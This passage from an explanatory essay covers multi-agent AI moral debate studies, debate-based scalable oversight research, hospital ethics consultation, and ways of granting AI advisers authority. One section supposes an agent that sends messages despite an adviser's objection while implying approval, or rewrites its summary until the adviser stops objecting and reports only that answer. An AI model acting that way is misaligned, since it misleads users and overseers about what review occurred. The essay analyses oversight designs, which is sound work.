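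The evidence for these explanations is less clear than the evidence for the shift itself. When the researchers averaged the models' answers to one questionnaire, the pattern looked much like that of human groups. They also suggest that groups of models may become more impartial between strangers and people close to them. But in the results for individual models, impartiality fell significantly in three models and rose significantly in none, while acceptance of direct harm rose significantly in five of the six.

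The remedy depends on the reason for the shift. Better information about a plan's benefits may change the minds of a group of people who overestimated them, but it won't correct a group of models that has started to give a rule less weight.

### Speaking first or second

A developer could instead build a panel from different models, but their speaking order may decide the outcome. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated who was at fault in personal conflicts that had divided an online forum. In parallel debates, each model gave its verdict before seeing the others' and could revise it in up to three further rounds. In turn-taking debates, each model answered after seeing what the earlier speakers had said. The researchers ran more than 30,000 debates, including about 15,000 that added open-source models.

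In parallel debates, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict. It did so in 3.1 percent of debates with Claude and 0.6 percent of debates with Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28 to 41 percent. But when the models took turns, GPT-4.1 was the most likely of the three to follow the others. Each earlier speaker in a round who chose a particular verdict multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it by about nine. Earlier speakers had almost no such effect on Claude.

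GPT-4.1 and Claude gave the same verdict in 66 percent of cases when neither had seen the other's answer. After one round, they agreed in nearly 90 percent of cases when Claude answered first, but in only 40 percent when GPT-4.1 did. A developer who saw only the 90 percent figure would overestimate how often the two models agree independently.

When all three models took turns, nearly every debate ended in consensus, but the verdict could depend on the speaking order. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the models cleared the person telling the story in over 70 percent of the debates. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

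When models in parallel debates moved from disagreement to agreement, their explanations also came to appeal to more of the same values. One model may have found the other's reasons convincing, or it may have used them to justify a verdict it had already decided to accept.

When the researchers told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. The researchers ran each debate only once, and newer models have replaced all three, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that how readily a model changes its verdict can depend on the debate format.

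### The effect of a single ally

More recent models can resist a majority, especially if one other member agrees with them. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked seven models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then told three copies of each model to argue for or against its original answer, and the model judged again after reading their arguments. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the probability each model gave its original answer.

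| Model | Three supporters | One supporter, two opponents | Three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | +25 | −9 | −36 |
| GPT-4o | +13 | +27 | −15 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | +17 | +31 | −13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +32 | +39 | +25 |

Phi-4, a small model, lost confidence steadily as opposition grew. The other three models were most confident when they had one ally against two opponents. Classic conformity experiments found something similar in people, who often give in to a unanimous group but hold out if even one person agrees with them.

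Wang and Koch conclude that more capable models are more independent. Under unanimous opposition, the probability of the original answer fell below half in 41.5 percent of trials with the five more capable models and 91.5 percent with the two less capable ones. But GPT-5.4, one of the newest models in the study, lost 38 points against three opponents, slightly more than Phi-4. The less capable group had only two models, both fairly old, so the study cannot separate the effect of ability from that of age.

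Resistance isn't always good, either. The researchers chose the opinions of the other copies, so the number on each side was no evidence of which answer was better. A model that holds firm may be keeping a sound judgment or ignoring a good objection. The models also gave less weight to opinions far from their own, so an adviser might dismiss an objection that should make it reconsider.

### Two advisers arguing before a judge

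A developer can have two models argue for opposite answers, rather than seek agreement, and let a third party decide. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested the idea with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges answered difficult questions about a story they had not read. In a debate, two people who had read the story argued for different answers and could quote short passages to the judge. In a consultancy, one person argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies.

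*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debates between AI models help judges reach correct answers. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without help. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, presumably because a persuasive debater has an advantage when arguing for the correct answer.

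Later in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy in every kind of task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text the judges could not see, but the results were mixed in other tasks.

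The consultant in these experiments has to defend an assigned answer even if it is wrong, while a hospital ethics consultant should explain the reasons on each side. The results therefore suggest that one adviser with a fixed position is risky when nobody else can challenge it, but they don't show that two ethics advisers are better than one honest adviser. Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to real advice. Wrong answers still convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy.

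A bigger difference is that all these questions had known answers, so the researchers could count how often the judge was right. They couldn't do that for the question of whether the daughter should send her father messages in his dead wife's name. Debate might still help with the facts of such a case. A model arguing against the messages would have good reason to search the family's emails and quote the father's request that his children never lie to him. But a debate between sending the messages and refusing could also leave out a third option, such as playing him a recording of his wife's real voice.

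*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* cites a finding by Radharapu and colleagues (2025) that models take firmer positions on questions without an agreed answer when researchers cast them as debaters or judges. A debate could therefore make a difficult moral question look more settled than it is.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, studied a different kind of debate, in which several models discuss a question and then vote. On seven sets of questions with known answers, most of the benefit came from the vote, not the discussion. Suppose three advisers are each right 80 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes. A majority of them will be right about 90 percent of the time without any discussion. If they always make the same mistakes, that figure stays at 80 percent.

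### Moral parliaments and simulated panels

Some proposals give each member of a group a different moral outlook. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes how someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament where each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The theories' delegates then bargain and vote.

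Under ordinary majority voting, delegates for a theory with 60 percent of the seats could ignore the rest. So the delegates bargain as if the vote were a lottery in which an option with 40 percent of the votes has a 40 percent chance of winning. This gives the larger side a reason to compromise. In the father's case, a delegate who cares most about his comfort might give up the messages in his wife's name if a delegate who cares most about honesty agrees that the family does not have to remind him of her death every evening.

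A developer could use models as the delegates, but someone would still have to decide which moral theories are represented and how many delegates each gets. If the developer decides, it can shape the advice without interfering in the debate. A model may also represent a moral theory crudely, and if the same model plays every delegate, they may all overlook the same fact.

Other panels represent both moral theories and the people a decision affects. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a program in which six simulated characters debated how to share scarce ventilators during the Covid pandemic. They included an intensive care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results. After opening statements and rebuttals, they voted in secret on four policies. The researcher then replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care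 ethicist with a legal specialist and a Kantian, who stresses moral duties, and ran the debate again.

Both panels voted four to two for the same policy, which ranked patients by their chance of survival and broke ties with a weighted lottery. But of the four characters who sat on both panels, only the disability-rights advocate voted the same way twice. The nurse and the consequentialist had wanted to let doctors move a ventilator to a patient with better prospects, but they switched to the lottery policy when the legal specialist was on the panel. The virtue ethicist, who judges actions by the character they express, switched from the lottery policy to one that ruled out moving a ventilator for another patient's benefit.

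The policy won in both panels, but for different reasons. Without the full record, a reader would think the second panel had confirmed the first. Readers can also use the record to see which facts to check, since the legal specialist's warnings about lawsuits helped to change votes and the characters sometimes cited studies that do not exist. Each panel debated only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

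The researcher offers ADEPT as a laboratory for examining arguments, not as a source of correct answers. That limit is sensible because a simulated disability-rights advocate can raise a point that a hospital board had forgotten, but the board would still have to ask disabled patients in its city what they want.

### Setting up a panel of AI advisers

Nobody has tested a panel of advisers on an AI agent's real decisions, so what follows is inferred from these experiments. Suppose the daughter's agent consults three adviser models. Each should read the emails and write down its judgment and reasons before seeing the others' answers. Human panels sometimes do this too. *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model*, a paper on assessing animal welfare, describes experts who scored cases independently, discussed them, and then reported an average score without trying to reach consensus.

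The program should store these first judgments but be careful about showing them to the advisers again, because reminding an adviser of its first answer could make it stick to that answer for no good reason. In another experiment, Wang and Koch gave models an invented opinion and varied whose opinion they said it was. GPT-4o shifted its preference to match 91 percent of the time when they presented the opinion as the model's own previous answer, but only 17 percent of the time when they attributed it to another AI. The effect was much weaker in newer models.

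If the advisers then discuss the case, the program should have them answer in parallel or run the discussion several times in different orders. If the panel supports the messages when one adviser speaks first but opposes them when another does, the program should tell the agent that the advisers have no stable view, because reporting only one result would mislead it.

The final advice should include any disagreement. Pearlman recommends that when a hospital team cannot agree, its note in the patient's record should set out the arguments and counterarguments. If two advisers accept the messages and the third objects because of the father's request, the agent needs to see that objection, since a two-to-one vote alone would omit the most important fact in the case.

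Keshmirian and colleagues suggest adding a dissenting voice to groups of models. A developer could instruct one adviser to look for the best objection to whatever the others favour. But an adviser that always objects will also object to good plans, so the program should label its role and not count its objection as an independent vote.

Three advisers can reach the same first judgment and all be wrong, because models' errors are often correlated. Unanimity after a discussion is weaker evidence, since one adviser may have swayed the others by argument or just by speaking first. A developer should therefore test the panel on cases that people have reviewed, and compare it with a single adviser given the same total reasoning time and with a vote without discussion. If the vote works as well as the panel, the discussion only adds computation and a risk that one model will mislead the others.

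A panel also does not need to meet for every request. The agent could ask two different advisers separately and start a discussion only if they disagree, much as the Veterans Affairs guide tells hospitals to match the form of consultation to the case. This would save effort on simple requests, but if both advisers made the same mistake, the panel would never see it, so people would also have to read a sample of the cases where the advisers agreed.

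## Should an adviser recommend an answer, and must anyone follow it?

An ethics consultant can say which course she thinks is right, list the courses she finds acceptable, or help the parties work out their own answer. Ethicists have argued about which of these she should do since hospitals first set up ethics committees. In most hospitals nobody has to follow her advice, so how much it should count is a separate question.

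### Five views of the consultant's role

The main positions differ on how much the consultant's own judgment should shape the outcome. The table applies them to the dispute over Mrs. Ludford's intensive care.

| View | What the consultant does | In the Ludford case |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Settles on the right answer and presses it on the parties | Tells everyone that treatment must stop |
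| Pure consensus | Accepts whatever the parties agree on | Accepts any agreement, even one that ignores her written wishes |
| Ethics facilitation | Helps the parties agree within accepted ethical and legal limits | Rules out ignoring her wishes, but leaves the other options open |
| Mediation | Works as a neutral third party to settle the conflict | Looks for terms both sides can accept, such as two more weeks of treatment |
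| Directive counsel | Recommends the course she thinks best, which the parties may refuse | Says whether she would continue treatment, and why |

ASBH has become more cautious about consultants giving their opinions. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* (Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi, 2018) reports that the 1998 edition of ASBH's *Core Competencies* let consultants give a personal moral judgment if they justified it and labelled it as their own. The 2011 edition warned that recommending one course when several are justified would be unacceptably authoritarian.

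ASBH's 2024 draft still allows recommendations. Most concern the process, such as trying to reach the patient's daughter or holding another family meeting in a week. Consultants should also recommend against an unethical plan. If only one plan is justifiable, they should explain why the others are not. If several are acceptable, they should be careful about favouring one.

The draft describes a dying patient who clearly wants her treatment withdrawn but agrees to wait because her family presses her. The consultant may talk to the family about respecting the patient's values, but should not unduly influence her choice. Facilitation can be neutral about what the patient decides but not about who decides, because telling the family that the decision belongs to her already strengthens her position.

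Mediators object to recommendations for a different reason. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) summarises their view that a recommendation in a conflict often marks one party as the loser and does not help the parties move on. That is a good reason for restraint with the Ludfords, who already distrust the hospital. It matters less when a doctor is unsure what to do and nobody is in conflict.

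### The case for directive counsel

Frush and Curlin (2026), in *Who am I to Say?*, think facilitation has made consultants too timid. They begin from the idea that a profession needs a goal by which people can judge its members' work. They take medicine's goal to be the patient's health, which they define, following the bioethicist Leon Kass, as "the well-working of the organism as a whole".

Frush and Curlin argue that ethics consultants have adopted a much narrower goal, helping people make the decisions they believe are right for themselves. A decision then counts as ethical merely because someone chose it freely, and consultants can no longer distinguish a free decision from a good one. A good doctor not only lists the options but also recommends the one that serves the patient's health, while respecting his right to refuse it. Frush and Curlin want consultants to give the same kind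 of advice, and to treat their training as "moral formation", in which they acquire wisdom as well as technique.

Their description of facilitation is somewhat unfair, since ASBH tells consultants to oppose unethical plans even when the parties chose them freely. But they are right that facilitation does little to help a family that has heard all the acceptable options and still asks what it should do.

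Agreeing on medicine's goal is harder. Frush and Curlin say it is health, but acknowledge that others would choose the relief of suffering, quality of life or the patient's preferences. Even two consultants who both care about health could disagree about whether intensive care serves Mrs. Ludford's, since it may keep her body working but will not restore her awareness. Frush and Curlin also suggest that assisted suicide conflicts with medicine's purpose. A patient who disagrees may still get a consultant who holds that view, because patients rarely choose their ethics consultant.

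Gasparetto and colleagues defend recommendations on more modest grounds. They point out that a consultant can recommend without deciding, just as a heart specialist can advise a colleague without taking over the patient. A consultant should hear all parties fairly and give her reasons openly, but she can care about the outcome. She may state her own moral view if she makes clear that it is hers. This works only if listeners understand that they can refuse. Phebe Mantha's parents did not understand that they could, and they gave way to a committee that could only advise.

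### What consultants do in practice

American consultants recommend a single course in nearly half their cases. The national surveys by Fox and colleagues asked how consultations ended:

| Result of the consultation | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| One best course of action | 46% | 46.3% |
| A range of acceptable actions | 41% | 49.6% |
| No specific recommendation | 13% | 4.1% |

Consultants have therefore become more likely to make a recommendation, but the share of single recommendations has barely changed despite ASBH's 2011 warning.

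Ethics consultation services differ widely in how often they recommend a single best course. In 2018, 14.6 percent of services never did and 7.7 percent always did. Small caseloads probably explain some of these differences, since a service with one case a year can only have a rate of 0 or 100 percent. In the averages, such a service also counts as much as one with 70 cases.

A consultant who recommends only one option has not necessarily imposed her view. That option may have been the only justifiable one, or the parties may have already agreed on it. *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology* reports a series of 27 consultations, 21 of which ended with a recommendation that everyone involved accepted.

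Schmitz and colleagues studied when people want a recommendation, using 243 consultations at a German university hospital between 2008 and 2019. The service always began with facilitation and made a recommendation if someone asked for one or if the parties settled on something clearly unethical. Of the 236 consultations with a recorded result, 131 (55.5 percent) ended in a recommendation. The parties had asked for all of these, and the consultants never had to intervene over an unethical plan.

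Recommendations were more common when a doctor had requested the consultation. They followed 57 percent of facilitated meetings with staff alone, but only 17 percent of those with relatives. People also asked for recommendations less often when the case involved a personal conflict. Perhaps relatives and staff who talk to each other find an answer themselves, or relatives do not know they can ask for a recommendation. The study covered one hospital and had no random assignment, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

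In the San Diego survey by Cederquist and colleagues, some staff who would not call the ethics service again said they had disagreed with its recommendations, while others complained that the recommendations were not specific enough.

### Can anyone be an expert on right and wrong?

Whether consultants should recommend an answer depends partly on whether they are any better than other people at finding one. The argument that they are runs roughly as follows:

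1. Some people know more about moral theories and concepts, reason more carefully, find the relevant facts, and have more time to think.
2. These advantages help them reach better answers to moral questions.
3. People who are unsure what to do have good reason to seek advice from those who reach better answers.
4. Ethics consultants have these advantages.
5. So people who are unsure have good reason to seek consultants' advice.

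The philosopher Peter Singer defended the core of this argument in the 1970s and thought moral philosophers generally had the advantages described in the first premise. In *Artificial moral experts*, Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) defend the idea of moral expertise against four common objections.

Two of the objections are to the second premise. One is that ethics contains no objective truths for an expert to know. Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that people recognise experts in film criticism and economics, where much depends on judgment, and that an expert's answer can be better reasoned even if nobody can prove it true. The other objection is that moral philosophers disagree. Rodríguez-López and Rueda answer that different theories often lead to the same conclusion, and that people can consult more than one expert, as they do in medicine.

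The first reply shows that some moral advice is better argued than the rest, but a family that hears a well-argued case for each side still has to choose. The second reply is less convincing when applied to hospitals than to philosophy in general, because the people Fox and Stocking surveyed often gave different advice on the same case.

H. Tristram Engelhardt, a philosopher and physician, argued that people from different moral traditions share too few starting points for any secular expert to give substantive answers that hold for all of them. A Catholic and a utilitarian may both reason flawlessly about Mrs. Ludford and reach different conclusions because they rank the value of life differently.

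The remaining two objections are that nobody needs a moral expert if everyone has a moral sense, and that people in a liberal society should make their own moral judgments. Giles Scofield, the critic of consultants' loyalties, similarly doubts that a pluralist democracy can recognise a profession of experts on right and wrong. Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that some people use their moral sense better than others, and that seeking advice doesn't take away a person's freedom any more than seeing a doctor does. Their reply is fair if the person chose the adviser and may ignore the advice, but it doesn't justify giving an adviser power over someone who rejects the adviser's values.

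The fourth premise is a factual claim about consultants, and it is doubtful for the many who have little formal training in ethics.

On a middle view, consultants are experts on the law, the main arguments and the limits the profession accepts, but not on which acceptable option is best. Turner and colleagues note that, under ASBH's standards, recommendations should fit the scholarly literature, professional statements, law and policy. A consultant with this expertise can tell Mrs. Ludford's doctors who may speak for her and why their wish to free a bed is a poor reason to stop treatment.

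Gasparetto and colleagues accept this first level of expertise and add a second, the ability to argue that one solution is better than the alternatives. They hesitate over a third, practical wisdom as a character trait, which is close to what Frush and Curlin hope to train. The first level is the easiest to test and the least likely to offend anyone, but it is of little help with the disagreement about goals between the Ludfords and the doctors.

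### Is it worse to defer on a moral question?

Few people would criticise a nurse who asks a pharmacist for the right dose of a drug and gives it without understanding the pharmacology. But suppose a doctor takes Mrs. Ludford off a ventilator because an ethics consultant recommended it, and when her daughter asks why, can say only that the consultant thought it was right. Even if the advice was sound, this seems a poor way to make such a decision.

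One explanation is that the doctor lacks understanding. She cannot answer the daughter, and she will not know what to do when the next patient differs in an important way. Rodríguez-López and Rueda stress that moral expertise requires understanding how the reasons fit together, and a recommendation alone does not convey that understanding.

Bad moral advice is also harder to detect than bad medical advice. A blood test can often reveal a wrong dose, but nobody may ever find out that Mrs. Ludford would have wanted to continue. Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest judging moral experts by how often they answer correctly, or by how things go for people who follow their advice. But a doctor who could reliably tell which answers were correct would need the expert less. The doctor also remains responsible for what she does, even when she acts on someone else's advice.

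People who defend deference reply that the patient matters more than the doctor's understanding. A doctor who has argued with the Ludfords for weeks may be too angry to judge fairly, and relying on someone calmer could protect the patient. Rodríguez-López and Rueda go further and suggest that not seeking advice when one is too involved may be a moral failing. Much of what consultants say is also factual or legal, and accepting their answer about who may speak for a patient is much like accepting expert advice about a dose.

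These replies give a doctor good reason to ask for advice and take the answer seriously, but less reason to follow a moral recommendation without an explanation, because the doctor can usually ask for one.

### An acting model that always defers, or never does

Some of these worries matter less for AI, though this is an inference from the human debate. Developers have little reason to care whether an acting model deserves credit for its decision, but they do have reason to care whether it understands the adviser's reasoning, because it will soon face a slightly different case.

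If the acting model always follows the adviser, the adviser makes the decision, whatever the developer calls it. People who want to know who decided should then examine the adviser's values and training. If the acting model may refuse, the benefit of the advice depends on how well the model can tell good advice from bad.

Suppose that, in 100 cases with two options each, the acting model would choose badly in 10 without advice and the adviser would choose badly in 8, including 3 cases where both would. They would then disagree in 12 cases, and the adviser would have the better answer in 7 of them.

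| What the acting model does when they disagree | Bad decisions in 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Keeps its own answer | 10 |
| Picks one of the two answers at random | 9 |
| Always follows the adviser | 8 |
| Weighs the reasons and chooses well 9 times out of 12 | 6 |

Freedom to refuse helps here only if the acting model settles more than 7 of the 12 disagreements correctly. If it settles fewer than 7 correctly, deferring would be better. No policy prevents the 3 bad decisions that both models would make.

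An acting model that is free to refuse advice can also use the consultation to make its decision look approved. Suppose an adviser objects to the daughter's plan to have an agent message her father in his dead wife's name. The agent sends the messages anyway and tells her it "consulted an ethics adviser". That is true, but she will probably assume that the adviser approved. An agent could also rewrite its summary until the adviser stops objecting and then report only the last answer. Training that rewards finished tasks could produce both habits in an agent that has no intention to deceive.

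An adviser could also give no verdict. Rodríguez-López and Rueda argue that some AI systems could qualify as moral experts. Their example is SocrAI, an assistant proposed by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers that would help a person reason through a problem in dialogue. SocrAI is meant for people, but an adviser could question an acting model in the same way, such as by asking what the father once said about being lied to. A question would be harder than a verdict for the acting model to present as approval.

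### Four grants of authority

A developer can give an adviser four kinds of authority. It can let the adviser comment, require the acting model to reply to objections, let the adviser veto an action, or let the adviser refer the case to a person. This comparison comes from reasoning about one example, not from a trial.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent enter treatment orders for Mrs. Ludford, and the agent is about to order an end to intensive care. The adviser might misread an advance directive in her chart that clearly refuses such treatment, and wrongly object to the order. Or the agent might have mistaken another patient's directive for hers, and the adviser might wrongly approve.

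| Authority | If the adviser wrongly objects | If the adviser wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | The agent can check the directive and go ahead, or give in and continue treatment she refused | Treatment ends |
| Required reply | The agent must answer first, and can quote the directive | Treatment ends, with no objection to answer |
| Veto | Treatment she refused continues until someone lifts the veto | Treatment ends |
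| Referral to a human | Treatment continues until a doctor reads the directive and overrules the adviser | Treatment ends, and no doctor sees the case |

The last column is the same in every row because all four depend on the adviser noticing a problem. For a decision this irreversible, a rule should therefore send the order to a doctor regardless of the two models' outputs.

The four differ more when the adviser objects. A comment does the least damage if the objection is wrong, but the agent can ignore a correct one. Requiring a reply makes the agent address the objection and gives people something to check afterwards, though the agent might still write a plausible reply that had nothing to do with its decision.

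A veto gives the best protection when the adviser is right and the agent is wrong. Its risks depend on what the adviser can block. If the adviser can only block a decision to end treatment, a mistaken veto keeps Mrs. Ludford alive and can be corrected later, though she may endure weeks of care she refused. If the adviser can also block a decision to continue treatment, a mistaken veto could kill her. A developer should therefore decide for each kind of action whether an adviser may veto it.

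Referral gives the decision to a doctor, who can visit the patient and talk to her family. But the doctor may be slow to respond or may simply trust the adviser. People also pay less attention when they have to approve many requests, as Anthropic found with its programming agent. Referral works best if the adviser uses it rarely and sends the doctor the directive itself along with both models' reasons.

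### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

AI companies were arguing about a much larger version of this question in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

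Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

Rival executives defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had given a lecture criticising what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*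 (2026) quotes him as saying that people share it because they think AI control is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), and noted that the views were his own.

Anthropic told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would also accept limits on how autonomously AI builds its successors.

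Mills reported in a second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

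In public, the companies' leaders all oppose handing the government of society to AI. They have said less about decisions that are smaller than governing but harder to score than driving. Ending one patient's life support is a single task, but neither Amodei's distinction nor the comparison with cars settles who should decide it. Almost everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, but even if a model could predict Mrs. Ludford's survival more accurately than any doctor, her family and doctors would still disagree about whether her treatment should aim for survival.
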